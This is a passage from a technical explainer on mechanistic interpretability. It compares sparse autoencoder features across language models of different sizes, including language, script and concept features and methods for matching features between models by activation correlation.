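Open models are easier to compare with the one-layer model, because anyone can run both on the same text. Google DeepMind has published dictionaries for its Gemma models: Gemma Scope (2024) for Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope 2 (2025) for Gemma 3. These models are smaller than the leading commercial ones but far larger than the one-layer model.

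Gao and colleagues devised a test that would make a useful halfway step. They assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks for properties they expected a good dictionary to capture, such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each task, they took every feature in turn and fitted two numbers, w and b, so that

P(yes) = σ(w zᵢ + b)

came as close as possible to the correct labels. Here zᵢ is the feature's strength before the SAE discards the small values, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They kept the score of the best feature. For GPT-4, the scores improved as the SAE trained, even though the training never used the labels, and they beat the scores of individual entries of the residual stream.

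A researcher could write a 62nd task, "is this string base64?", and run it on the dictionaries of any number of models, even if they use different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens). A good score in each model would show that each dictionary has a feature for base64. It would be less informative than an activation correlation, because it wouldn't show whether the features also agree on the odd cases, as the two one-layer models' base64 features do. This kind of test also finds only the features the researcher thought to look for, and Gao and colleagues concede that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

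### From formulas to ratings

The one-layer study used formulas to check its DNA, base64 and script features. Templeton and colleagues did not use this method because there is no comparable formula for abstract features, such as one for discussions of neuroscience.

They asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to do the judging. It read passages on which a feature fired, together with a description of the feature, and gave each passage a rating:

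- 0 if the feature was irrelevant to the passage
- 1 if it was vaguely related, or related to something further away
- 2 if it was loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to what was nearby
- 3 if it cleanly identified the highlighted text

They did this with about 1,000 activations for each of four features, which they chose for being easy to interpret. The ratings were uniformly high when the features fired strongly and lower when they fired weakly. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, seems to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

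The change was sensible for Sonnet, but it makes comparison with the one-layer model much harder. A rating covers only text on which the feature fires, whereas the correlation with a formula also counts text that the feature misses. A feature that fired on a quarter of all DNA tokens and nowhere else would get a 3 from Opus every time, yet its correlation with a perfect on/off indicator for DNA would be only 0.5. A feature in another model that fired on a different quarter would also get a 3 every time, but the correlation between the two features would be about zero.

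Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had more trouble measuring how often features fail to activate on text about their concepts. Generating unbiased text about a concept is difficult, and a feature may represent something narrower than its label suggests, in which case it should stay inactive on much of the text that fits the label.

Matching features by their labels becomes less reliable as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature from earlier research that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" still scores well, because the scoring method mostly rewards covering the cases where the feature fires and penalizes false positives only slightly. Larger dictionaries have more of these narrow features, so a broad feature in a small model and a narrow one in a large model can easily get the same label.

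The formulas for the one-layer model's features can still be used with a model of Sonnet's size. With Sonnet's token frequencies, one could compute the DNA, base64, Arabic and Hebrew scores on any text and look for the Sonnet feature that correlates most strongly with each. This would allow the two models to be compared by the same measure for at least four concepts.

To test how features affect behaviour, the researchers held them at artificial values, as the one-layer study had done. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the label describes what the feature does, but it provides no measurement to compare with the one-layer model.

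In the one-layer models, features that fired alike also tended to have similar effects. It is less clear that this holds in Sonnet. On two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues switched off each active feature and recorded how much the prediction changed. The size of the change had a correlation of only 0.12 with how strongly the feature fired. One prompt was about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, had one of the five largest effects on the answer but was only the 70th most strongly active. These figures compare different features within one model, so they don't directly show that matched features in two models would have different effects, but they do show that features matched by firing need a separate check on their effects.

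### How common does a concept have to be?

A dictionary is much more likely to have a feature for a concept that comes up often. Templeton and colleagues noticed this when they tested how complete their dictionaries were. They gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote explanations of those features, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. Sonnet can list every London borough, but the 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

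They then studied 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated each one's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. In each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a feature nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

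| Sonnet dictionary | Live features | Rough threshold for a concept to get a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1 million | one token in 1 million |
| 4 million | about 2.7 million | one token in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | about 12 million | one token in 12 million |

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features.

DNA sequences probably aren't rare by this standard. The one-layer dictionary A/1 had a DNA feature among only about 3,900 live features. If the same rule held there, DNA would make up at least roughly one in 4,000 tokens of the Pile. It would have to be roughly 250 times rarer in the training text of the smallest Sonnet dictionary to fall below even that dictionary's threshold. All three Sonnet dictionaries should therefore probably have a DNA feature under this rule, provided that Sonnet represents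 DNA at its middle layer.

This prediction is a long extrapolation. The rule comes from single words in one large model, while a DNA sequence runs over many tokens. Nobody has checked that the rule holds for a dictionary 250 times smaller, trained on a different kind of activation, and Anthropic has not published the make-up of Sonnet's training data. Still, anyone with access to the dictionaries could test the prediction by typing in a few DNA sequences.

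A big dictionary may also split DNA across several features. Sonnet's 1-million dictionary has one San Francisco feature, which becomes two features in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. If a DNA feature split the same way, into eleven on/off features that fire on separate, equal shares of the original's tokens, each one's correlation with the original would be about 1/√11, or 0.30. A researcher looking for the best match to the one-layer model's DNA feature might then report that there is no good match, even though the eleven features together cover exactly the same text. The smallest Sonnet dictionary is probably the best place to look for a match.

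A missing feature also doesn't mean that the model lacks the concept. The model can identify New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. The frequency result could reflect how often a concept appears in the model's training data or in the SAE's. We can't tell which, because Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to Sonnet's.

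Enlarging the dictionary can add new features as well as split existing ones. The 4-million and 34-million dictionaries have a group of earthquake features whose directions are close to those of San Francisco features, and the researchers found no corresponding features nearby in the 1-million dictionary.

### What the larger models add

The one-layer model had nothing close to CLIP's neurons for particular people or emotions, but Sonnet's dictionaries have features for both. The features for Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin fire on descriptions of the person and on relevant history. When Sonnet completed "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the two features with the largest effects on its choice of "sad" over "happy" were one for sadness and one for wanting time alone.

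One of the most striking features fires on errors in code. It responds to the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on other errors, such as division by zero and invalid input to a function. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at a high value, Sonnet produced an error message for code that had no bug. When they held it at a large negative value, Sonnet predicted the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug.

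Another feature fires on functions that add numbers. It also fires on a function called "bar" that does no addition itself but calls another function that does. The name "bar" is the same whether or not the function leads to addition, so the feature can't be tracking the name. When the researchers amplified the feature on a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3 instead of 2. This feature is much more abstract than one that predicts "denominator" after "the" in mathematical prose.

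Several features also respond to images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on pictures of the bridge. A feature for backdoors in software fires on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. The one-layer model itself was trained only on text, so it couldn't have learned features that respond to images.

Features like these don't represent the whole dictionary, because Templeton and colleagues went looking for them. Even among Sonnet's code features, most seem fairly narrow. The features for basic Python syntax carry over to Java to some extent, but not to more distant languages such as Haskell. The researchers expected more abstract features to span many programming languages, but the code error feature was the only concrete example they had found.

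It also isn't certain that the model's size explains the difference. The Sonnet dictionaries are hundreds or thousands of times larger than A/1, and even the largest one-layer dictionary was only an eighth the size of the smallest Sonnet dictionary. The Sonnet dictionaries were also trained on activations from the middle of a deep network, where the researchers expected abstract features to be, and a one-layer model has no middle layer.

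Some features could be harder to match across models because they are more abstract. The researchers removed the English from the opening sentences of Wikipedia's articles on the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In every example they show, the bridge feature was the strongest feature on average. The one-layer model's Arabic and Hebrew features depend on the script and fire whatever the text is about, so none of them is an obvious match for a feature that responds to a subject across scripts.

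## What happens to language features as models grow?

Researchers use "language feature" for at least three kinds of feature. A script feature fires on particular letters in any language. A language-identity feature fires on text in one language, such as French. A concept feature fires on a subject, such as bridges, in any language. These three kinds may change in different ways as models grow.

Serbian shows the difference well, because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Suppose a model had one ideal feature of each kind and read a sentence about a bridge in four versions:

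| Version of the sentence | Cyrillic-script feature | Serbian-language feature | Bridge feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic letters | fires | fires | fires |
| Serbian in Latin letters | silent | fires | fires |
| Russian | fires | silent | fires |
| English | silent | silent | fires |

As far as anyone has tested, the one-layer model's Arabic and Hebrew features are script features. Persian, which uses Arabic letters with a few additions, should score about as well as Arabic on the formula for the Arabic feature. The French and German features in the one-layer model and the German features in Smith's six-layer model are language-identity features, since French and German share most of their alphabet with English. None of the small-model features described so far is a concept feature in this sense.

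### The French neuron

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for language identity in single MLP neurons of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did not train SAEs.

Their method, sparse probing, trains a classifier to recognise a property of the text using only k neurons. When k is 1, this identifies the single neuron that best separates, for example, French from other languages. The classifier used each neuron's average activation over a whole passage, so it could have picked a neuron that fires only on French nouns. To rule this out, the researchers also recorded the neuron's activation on every token. They found neurons that fire almost exclusively in one context, including one for French, one for code in the programming language Go and one for US patent documents.

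The French neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French, so it isn't a perfect detector. Gurnee and colleagues add that proving a neuron responds to only one thing is extremely hard, because a random sample of text will probably miss a very rare second use.

A neuron labelled "French" can have far less effect on predictions in a larger model. In the 70-million-parameter model, setting one such neuron to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the increase was only 0.2%, a fortieth as much. The larger model has about 44 times as many neurons (roughly 524,000 against 12,000), so the smaller effect is about what one would expect if the processing of French were spread over proportionately more neurons. Two models are too few to establish this, and the larger one may have other ways to recognise French.

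Gurnee and colleagues think two processes explain how neurons change with scale. Larger models can have neurons for rarer properties that smaller models leave out. They can also replace one broad neuron with several narrow ones, much as larger dictionaries split features. For example, a small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and online shouting. A French neuron could split similarly, but they didn't report a case of it.

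### Scoring, removing and using language features

Two years later, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for language-specific features in the published dictionaries of three larger open models. These were Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 2, 9 and 8 billion parameters. The dictionaries cover the residual stream at every layer. Each test sentence appears in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Chinese and Arabic, so differences in subject matter can't explain differences in how features fire across languages.

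They gave each feature a monolinguality score for each language. For feature s and language L,

ν(s, L) = μ(s, L) − γ(s, L)

Here μ is the feature's mean strength on text in L, and γ is the average of its mean strengths on the other nine languages. The highest-scoring features for a language count as its language-specific features. For most languages, one feature scored far above the rest. The researchers left English out of their later analyses because models tend to treat it differently.

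The score falls only slightly when a feature is shared between languages. A feature with a mean strength of 40 on French and zero on everything else has a French score of 40. If it also had a mean strength of 40 on Spanish, its French score would fall only to 40 − 40/9, or about 35.6, and its Spanish score would be the same. Something like this happens in Gemma 2 2B, where the second-ranked French feature in six of the layers is also one of the top two Spanish features.

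The score also can't separate a language from its script when no other language in the set uses that script, as with Thai, Korean and Arabic. A feature that merely detected Thai letters would get an excellent score.

In another experiment, they had GPT-4o write short sentences ending in a noun, then swapped the noun for its equivalent in another language. When a Korean noun followed Spanish words, the Spanish feature fired more strongly on it than when the noun stood alone, and the Korean feature fired less strongly. The noun itself was unchanged, so these features must also respond to the surrounding text. The shift was larger for French nouns than for Korean ones, and larger in deeper layers. The test was fairly small, with only five base sentences per language.

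To see what the features do, Deng and colleagues removed their directions from the residual stream:

x′ = x − (d̂ · x) d̂

where d̂ is the feature's direction, scaled to length one. This deletes whatever part of the activation x points along that direction. They removed the top two features for a language, one layer at a time, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The loss rose much more on that language than on the others, although the size of the effect varied a lot between layers. In some layers, removing two French features together hurt French predictions more than the sum of removing each alone.

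They also used the features to help switch a model's output from one language to another. The usual method adds a steering vector, which is the difference between the model's average activations on the two languages. Deng and colleagues added it only on tokens where a feature specific to the original language was firing. They applied their version at three layers and the ordinary method at one, because the ordinary method got worse with more layers. Their version produced a continuation in the intended language more often than the ordinary method in 21 of 27 combinations of model and language. In Gemma 2 9B, the success rate rose from 82.2% to 96.2% for Spanish but fell from 84.2% to 78.3% for Arabic. The removal experiment is better evidence about the features themselves, since in the steering experiment they only determine when a separately computed vector is added.

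Language features therefore recur in models with billions of parameters, at least by label, and they affect the models' predictions. Deng and colleagues did not test whether a French feature in one model correlates with a French feature in another.

### More sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines concept features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The 30 million features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns sparse features to stand in for the MLP neurons throughout a model.

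The researchers first asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It used many of the same features each time, including features for smallness, opposites and largeness. Of the 27 features in the shared part of the computation, 20 fired on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagram of every prompt.

Haiku also had features that track the language of the prompt, such as features for an opening quotation mark in French. When the researchers replaced these with the features for another language, Haiku gave the same answer in the new language. When they instead replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. The synonym swap required six times the features' normal strength, which is well outside Haiku's usual operating range.

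To find out how common this sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature that fired anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages, and each layer, they computed

overlap = (number of features that fire on both versions) / (number that fire on at least one)

They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, since some features fire on almost any text. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, and the increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs that don't share an alphabet. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a shorter account of the research, Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion"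 of its features between languages as the smaller model does.

This is good evidence that the larger model shares more features across languages, but it comes from comparing two models that may differ in more than size. Training on more French and Chinese text might also lead a model to share more features across those languages.

### Why language identity doesn't disappear

A model can share more features between languages and still keep its French features. Suppose 100 features fire on an English paragraph and 100 on its French translation. If 20 features fire on both, the overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. If 40 do, it is 40/160, or 0.25. The overlap more than doubles, but 60 features still fire only on the English and 60 only on the French. Even if 95 features fired on both, for an overlap of 0.90, each version would have five of its own that could mark its language.

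Some language features remain useful as models grow. A feature for largeness can't by itself determine whether the next word should be "large", "grand" or "大". The model also has to represent which language it is writing, and Haiku's language features do this. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) similarly reports that models share representations across languages, while a small set of language features in the final layers controls the output language. This fits the low overlap that Lindsey and colleagues found in the last layers, where a model has to turn a concept into particular words.

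Features shared across languages aren't perfectly neutral between them. In Haiku, the shared features for largeness often have a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. For those languages, the model relies more on features that promote a word in a specific language. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that English is the default output language.

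### Separating script, language and meaning

These comparisons cannot separate script from language, because English, French and Chinese differ in too many ways. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Serbian to separate the two. A fixed rule converts Serbian from Cyrillic to Latin letters without losing information, so both versions have the same words in the same order.

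Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations and used each in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Each version also had a paraphrase, which Claude wrote and native speakers checked, and an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison, making 3,600 texts in all. Karne ran them through Gemma-3-27B, recorded which features fired on the last token of each text, and computed the same overlap ratio as Lindsey and colleagues, averaged over all layers. The dictionaries had 16,384 features per layer.

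At one middle layer, about 22 features fired per text. The table's last column uses that number to convert each overlap into a rough count of shared features.

| Comparison | What differs | Mean overlap | Shared features, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | script | 0.73 | 19 |
| English and an English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 | 17 |
| Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | language | 0.50 | 15 |
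| English and a Russian paraphrase | script, language and wording | 0.39 | 12 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | everything, including meaning | 0.13 | 5 |

Changing the script had the smallest effect, less than even rewording a sentence in English. The comparison between English and the Russian paraphrase is the best evidence for concept features, because the two texts share only their meaning. Their overlap is three times that of unrelated sentences and peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

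The same pattern appeared in Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B, though the 1B results were noisier. It also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, with lower values (0.48 for script instead of 0.73). Karne concludes that the pattern holds across sizes, which is weaker than Lindsey and colleagues' claim that sharing increases with size.

Karne also tried dictionaries 16 times as large on Gemma-3-27B. The pattern was the same, but the overlaps were lower throughout, so overlaps from dictionaries of different sizes aren't directly comparable. If Haiku's dictionary was larger than the smaller model's, its size probably reduced Haiku's overlap and so is unlikely to explain Haiku's higher score.

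A study of other languages seems to contradict the Serbian result. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted text in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters, then identified the features that fire mostly for one language, separately for the original and converted text. The overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3, and the features for converted text had almost nothing in common with those for English. The separation persisted in the larger models Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, even though they could translate the converted text fairly well.

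Karne counted every feature that fired, while Verma and colleagues counted only features that are selective for a language, which excludes most concept features by design. Suppose 22 features fire on a sentence: 19 follow its meaning and grammar, and three identify its language but depend on the script. Converting the sentence to another alphabet could replace those three with three others. The overlap among language-identity features would then be zero, but the overlap among all features would still be 19/25, or 0.76, close to what Karne found.

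The results may also disagree because both Serbian scripts are in everyday use, whereas text that software has converted into Latin letters is rare in a model's training data. Some of the separation that Verma and colleagues found may come from how unusual the converted text is. Still, their result suggests that many features named after a language are partly script features, even in models with billions of parameters. If so, the one-layer model's Arabic and Hebrew features may have closer counterparts in large models than the distinction between script and language would suggest.

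### Concept features with gaps

Concept features don't cover all languages equally well. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, keeping only those whose automatically written labels on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, described a subject. Karne then checked how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the sentence.

At layer 53 of Gemma-3-27B, near the end of the model, the features missed 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of Serbian Latin versions and 34.6% of Serbian Cyrillic versions. A layer 40 feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The gap between the two Serbian scripts was negligible at layer 16 and grew with depth. It also appeared in the 1B and 12B models, so making the model larger didn't remove it.

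The selection method exaggerates the gap between English and Serbian, since the test included only features that fired on English and Russian. It can't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts, because the selection used no Serbian text. Karne suspects that the cause is training data, as Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages and Cyrillic is the less common of its two scripts online.

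Some of the misses were due to flawed labels. Karne read 60 misses and found that in 42% of them, the sentence did not contain the concept in the label, even though the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions. Yet 92% of the labels at least partly described the texts on which their features fired most strongly.

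## How can features from two different models be matched?

Comparisons between small and large models have so far mostly relied on labels, and Karne's misses show how imprecise labels can be. The alternative is to measure how similar two features are, but comparing their directions doesn't work across models.

### Why directions can't be compared directly

The usual measure of agreement between two directions of length one is their cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Both directions must have the same number of entries. Pythia-70M's residual stream has 512 numbers per token and Pythia-160M's has 768, so the cosine between a feature of one and a feature of the other is not defined.

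Even two models of the same width don't share a coordinate system. Suppose models A and B each have only two dimensions. In A, the base64 feature points along (1, 0) and the Hebrew feature along (0, 1). B has the same two features rotated by 90 degrees, so base64 points along (0, 1) and Hebrew along (−1, 0). The cosine between the two base64 features is 0, while the cosine between A's Hebrew feature and B's base64 feature is 1, so matching by direction would wrongly pair these last two.

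Feature directions from two SAEs trained on the same model can be compared directly, because both SAEs read the same activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) therefore uses cosines to compare two SAEs trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. In a similar comparison, EleutherAI, the research group behind the Pythia models, counts a feature as shared only if its direction and its encoder weights each have a cosine above 0.7 with those of its partner.

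### Is a rotation all that separates two models?

Jordan McCann, an independent researcher, argues in the LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* that independently trained models learn the same features, up to an unknown random rotation. The post is based on the paper *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. The experiments use a toy transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained to check whether brackets match, and nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds.

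McCann trained an SAE on one copy of Pythia and applied it to the activations of the others. The score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for a reconstruction no better than always guessing the average activation, and negative for anything worse. Depending on the layer, the mean score was between −2.11 and 0.75, and it was negative throughout the later layers. McCann then looked for the rotation that brings the two models' activations closest together:

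R = the rotation O that minimises ‖A₂O − A₁‖

A₁ and A₂ are tables with one row per token and one column per entry of the residual stream. Finding R is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and its exact solution can be computed from one batch of text. After the rotation, the same SAE scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

The rotations look random. A standard measure of a rotation's distance from the identity (no rotation) has an expected value of √(2 × 512) = 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions, and it averaged 31.99 over the Pythia models. This is good evidence that the coordinate systems of two training runs are unrelated. It isn't evidence that the models have the same features, because the best-fitting rotation between two models with entirely different features would look just as random.

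The reconstruction scores are also weaker evidence than they appear. In the toy model, McCann fed the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The noise scored 0.94 to 0.98, while the rotated activations of the other copies scored 0.976 to 0.990. A high score therefore shows mainly that two sets of activations have the same mean and covariance.

A more demanding check is whether individual features fire on the same tokens. McCann ran one SAE on two copies of Pythia and correlated each feature's activations between the two. The average correlation was below 0.08 at every layer before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. The test is strict, since separately trained SAEs might have found better counterparts, but "universal" in the paper's title is still too strong for this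 result.

The post also wrongly claims that earlier research reports cosines of around 0.9 between the feature directions of different models. It cites *Towards Monosemanticity*, *Scaling Monosemanticity* and three other works. But the median of 0.72 in *Towards Monosemanticity* is an activation correlation, not a cosine, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* trained all its dictionaries on a single model, so it has no second model to compare. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024), which the post also cites, pairs features by activation correlation because each model has its own coordinate system. It does report an average cosine of 0.9, but for two SAEs trained on the same one-layer model.

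McCann finds cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 between copies of Pythia, which are hard to reconcile with a random rotation between them. If one copy's directions were a random rotation of the other's, they should be random relative to the other's. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest match to a given direction has an expected cosine of at most about √(2 ln 4096 / 512), or 0.18.

One possible explanation is that the SAEs all started from the same random directions and hardly moved from them. McCann trained them on about 65,000 tokens (256 sequences of 256), whereas Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. The cosines would then reflect the shared starting points instead of learned features. This is only a guess, but giving each SAE a different seed would test it. Good reconstruction wouldn't rule it out. In an experiment on artificial data whose true features were known, *Sanity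 Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs explained 71% of the variance while recovering only 9% of the features.

### Matching features by when they fire

Procrustes works only for models of the same width, and it already needs to know which row of one table corresponds to which row of the other. The rows correspond because both models have read the same text. The standard way of matching features uses that text directly and never compares directions:

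1. Choose a body of text and run both models on it.
2. Check that both models cut the text into the same tokens, so that token 5,000 is the same piece of text for each.
3. Run each model's SAE and record the strength of every feature on every token.
4. Compute the activation correlation between each feature in one dictionary and each feature in the other.
5. For each feature, take the one with the highest correlation as its best match.

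Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used this procedure to compare Pythia-160M with a version of Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. They call the result the Max Pairwise Pearson Correlation (MPPC). For feature i of Pythia, it is

MPPC(i) = max over j of E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(uⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢ τⱼ)

where vᵢ is the strength of Pythia's feature i on a token, uⱼ is the strength of Mamba's feature j on the same token, μᵢ and μⱼ are their averages over the text, and σᵢ and τⱼ are their standard deviations. E means the average over all tokens. Subtracting the averages and dividing by the standard deviations makes the units irrelevant, so a feature whose strengths run from 0 to 5 can match one whose strengths run from 0 to 50.

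Wang and colleagues used a million tokens of web text and trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They compared each Pythia feature with the features from all of Mamba's layers, because they had no reason to assume that particular layers of the two models correspond. This required 174 billion correlations, between about 295,000 Pythia features and about 590,000 Mamba features. Computing them takes only a few running totals, including the sum of the products of the two strengths for each pair, so the individual strengths don't have to be stored.

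A pair of features with a higher MPPC isn't necessarily closer in meaning than a pair with a lower one. Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs and found that those with an MPPC near 1 were mostly simple features that fire on a single token, such as a prefix, a digit or a punctuation mark. More abstract features tended to score between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both features in a pair had the same theme, because the two might fire more strongly on different examples. Any fixed cut-off, such as 0.7, will therefore count more simple features than abstract ones as recurring.

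To check whether the change of architecture was lowering the scores, the search was repeated between Pythia-160M and a second copy of it trained from another seed. If an abstract feature has a maximum pairwise Pearson correlation (MPPC) of 0.5 with both Mamba and the second Pythia, the change of architecture did not lower its score, and the low score comes from the kind of feature it is.

### One partner or many

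Best matches aren't always mutual. If model A has one San Francisco feature and model B has eleven narrower ones, A's feature might be the best match for all eleven, but only one of them can be its best match.

Taking every feature's best match allows many-to-one matching, in which several features share a partner. One-to-one matching allows each feature at most one partner, and there are several ways to enforce this. Here are some invented correlations between two features of A and two of B:

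| | B's feature 1 | B's feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's feature 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A's feature 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In a simple example, models A and B have two features each. Many-to-one matching pairs both of A's features with B's feature 1, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.8. A greedy one-to-one method matches the most correlated pair first, at 0.9, which leaves A's feature 2 with B's feature 2, at 0.1. The Hungarian algorithm maximises the total correlation instead, so it matches A's feature 1 to B's feature 2 and A's feature 2 to B's feature 1, both at 0.8. For the same features, the average correlation is 0.85 with many-to-one matching, 0.5 with the greedy method and 0.8 with the Hungarian algorithm.

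Many-to-one matching is better for testing whether a small model's features have any counterpart in a large one, since it doesn't penalise the large dictionary for splitting features. To test whether two dictionaries are the same, one-to-one matching is better. However, if the dictionaries are the same size, the Hungarian algorithm gives every feature a partner, even features with no real counterpart, so researchers still have to discard the poor pairs. Lan and colleagues started from the best matches and discarded pairings in which several features shared a partner.

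### Models that cut text differently

The correlation requires two lists with one entry per token, and corresponding entries must refer to the same text. If one tokenizer splits the base64 string ICAgICAg into two tokens and another splits it into three, the lists have different lengths and their entries no longer line up. Lan and colleagues therefore compared only models that share a tokenizer. The Pythia and Mamba models that Wang and colleagues compared also share one.

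When two models split text into different tokens, their features can be correlated over stretches of text instead. The text is divided into windows of equal length, for example 20 characters, and a feature's value for each window is its highest strength on any token that overlaps it. Features in both models then have one value per window, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

Correlating features over windows can make different features look alike. Suppose one model's feature fires only on "New" in "New York" and another's fires only on "York". Their correlation is about zero over tokens, because they never fire together, but close to 1 over windows, because the two words usually fall in the same window. Shorter windows reduce this problem but bring back some of the mismatch between tokens. Window-based and token-based correlations are different measures, so their values aren't directly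 comparable.

Lan and colleagues also tried pairing features by meaning alone, which needs no shared tokens. This gave good results only in some cases.

### How good can a match be by chance?

To judge a best match, it helps to know how good a match two unrelated dictionaries would produce. The calculations below are the author's own and don't come from a published study.

Take two unrelated features that are dense, meaning that they have some varying strength on most tokens. Over N tokens, their correlation will differ from zero by about 1/√N, which is 0.001 for a million tokens. The best of M such correlations is at most about

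√(2 ln M) / √N

on average. With 24,576 candidates, this is 4.5 × 0.001, or 0.0045. Searching all 24 of Mamba's layers, with 590,000 candidates, raises it only to about 0.0052. By this standard, even a correlation of 0.05 would be far beyond chance.

Rare features are very different. Suppose two features are either on or off, each fires on just two tokens in a million, and they share one of those tokens. The correlation is

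(0.000001 − 0.000002²) / (0.000002 × 0.999998) ≈ 0.5

If two features each fire only twice, firing in the same place once gives them a match score of 0.5, which can look like a good match. For two features that fire at random places, the chance of this is about four in a million. But a feature compared with 24,576 such candidates has about a 9% chance of matching at least one of them at 0.5, and with 590,000 candidates the chance rises to about 90%. Real features don't fire at random, and two unrelated features that both respond to unusual text would coincide more often than this.

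Using more text and requiring a minimum number of firings makes chance matches less likely. If two features each fire on 100 tokens in a million, sharing one token gives a correlation of 0.01, and they would have to share 50 to reach 0.5. Bricken and colleagues took both precautions, whereas Lan and colleagues used only about 30,000 tokens for their Pythia models, whose dictionaries have 32,768 features. Under the same assumptions as before, a feature that fires twice in 30,000 tokens will almost certainly match some other feature at 0.5 by chance. Some of the pairs Lan and colleagues found may well be due to chance, although they got similar results with 90,000 tokens.

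Cosines also have a chance level, which can be well above zero. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compares SAEs trained from different seeds on a small transformer with 128 dimensions. The average best cosine levelled off at 0.73, which was 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries, so chance was about 0.30.

### Comparing how the features are arranged

Once the features are paired, we can also test whether the two models arrange them in the same way. For instance, if A's features for January and February point in similar directions and both are far from its feature for whales, is the same true in B? Lan and colleagues measured this with two scores, SVCCA and RSA. Both start from two tables of feature directions, one for each model, with paired features in the same row. The tables need the same number of rows, but their widths can differ.

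Representational similarity analysis (RSA) first computes the distance between every pair of feature directions within each model. It then lists the distances from both models in the same order and computes the Spearman correlation between the lists, which compares only their rankings. With n features, each list has n(n − 1)/2 distances.

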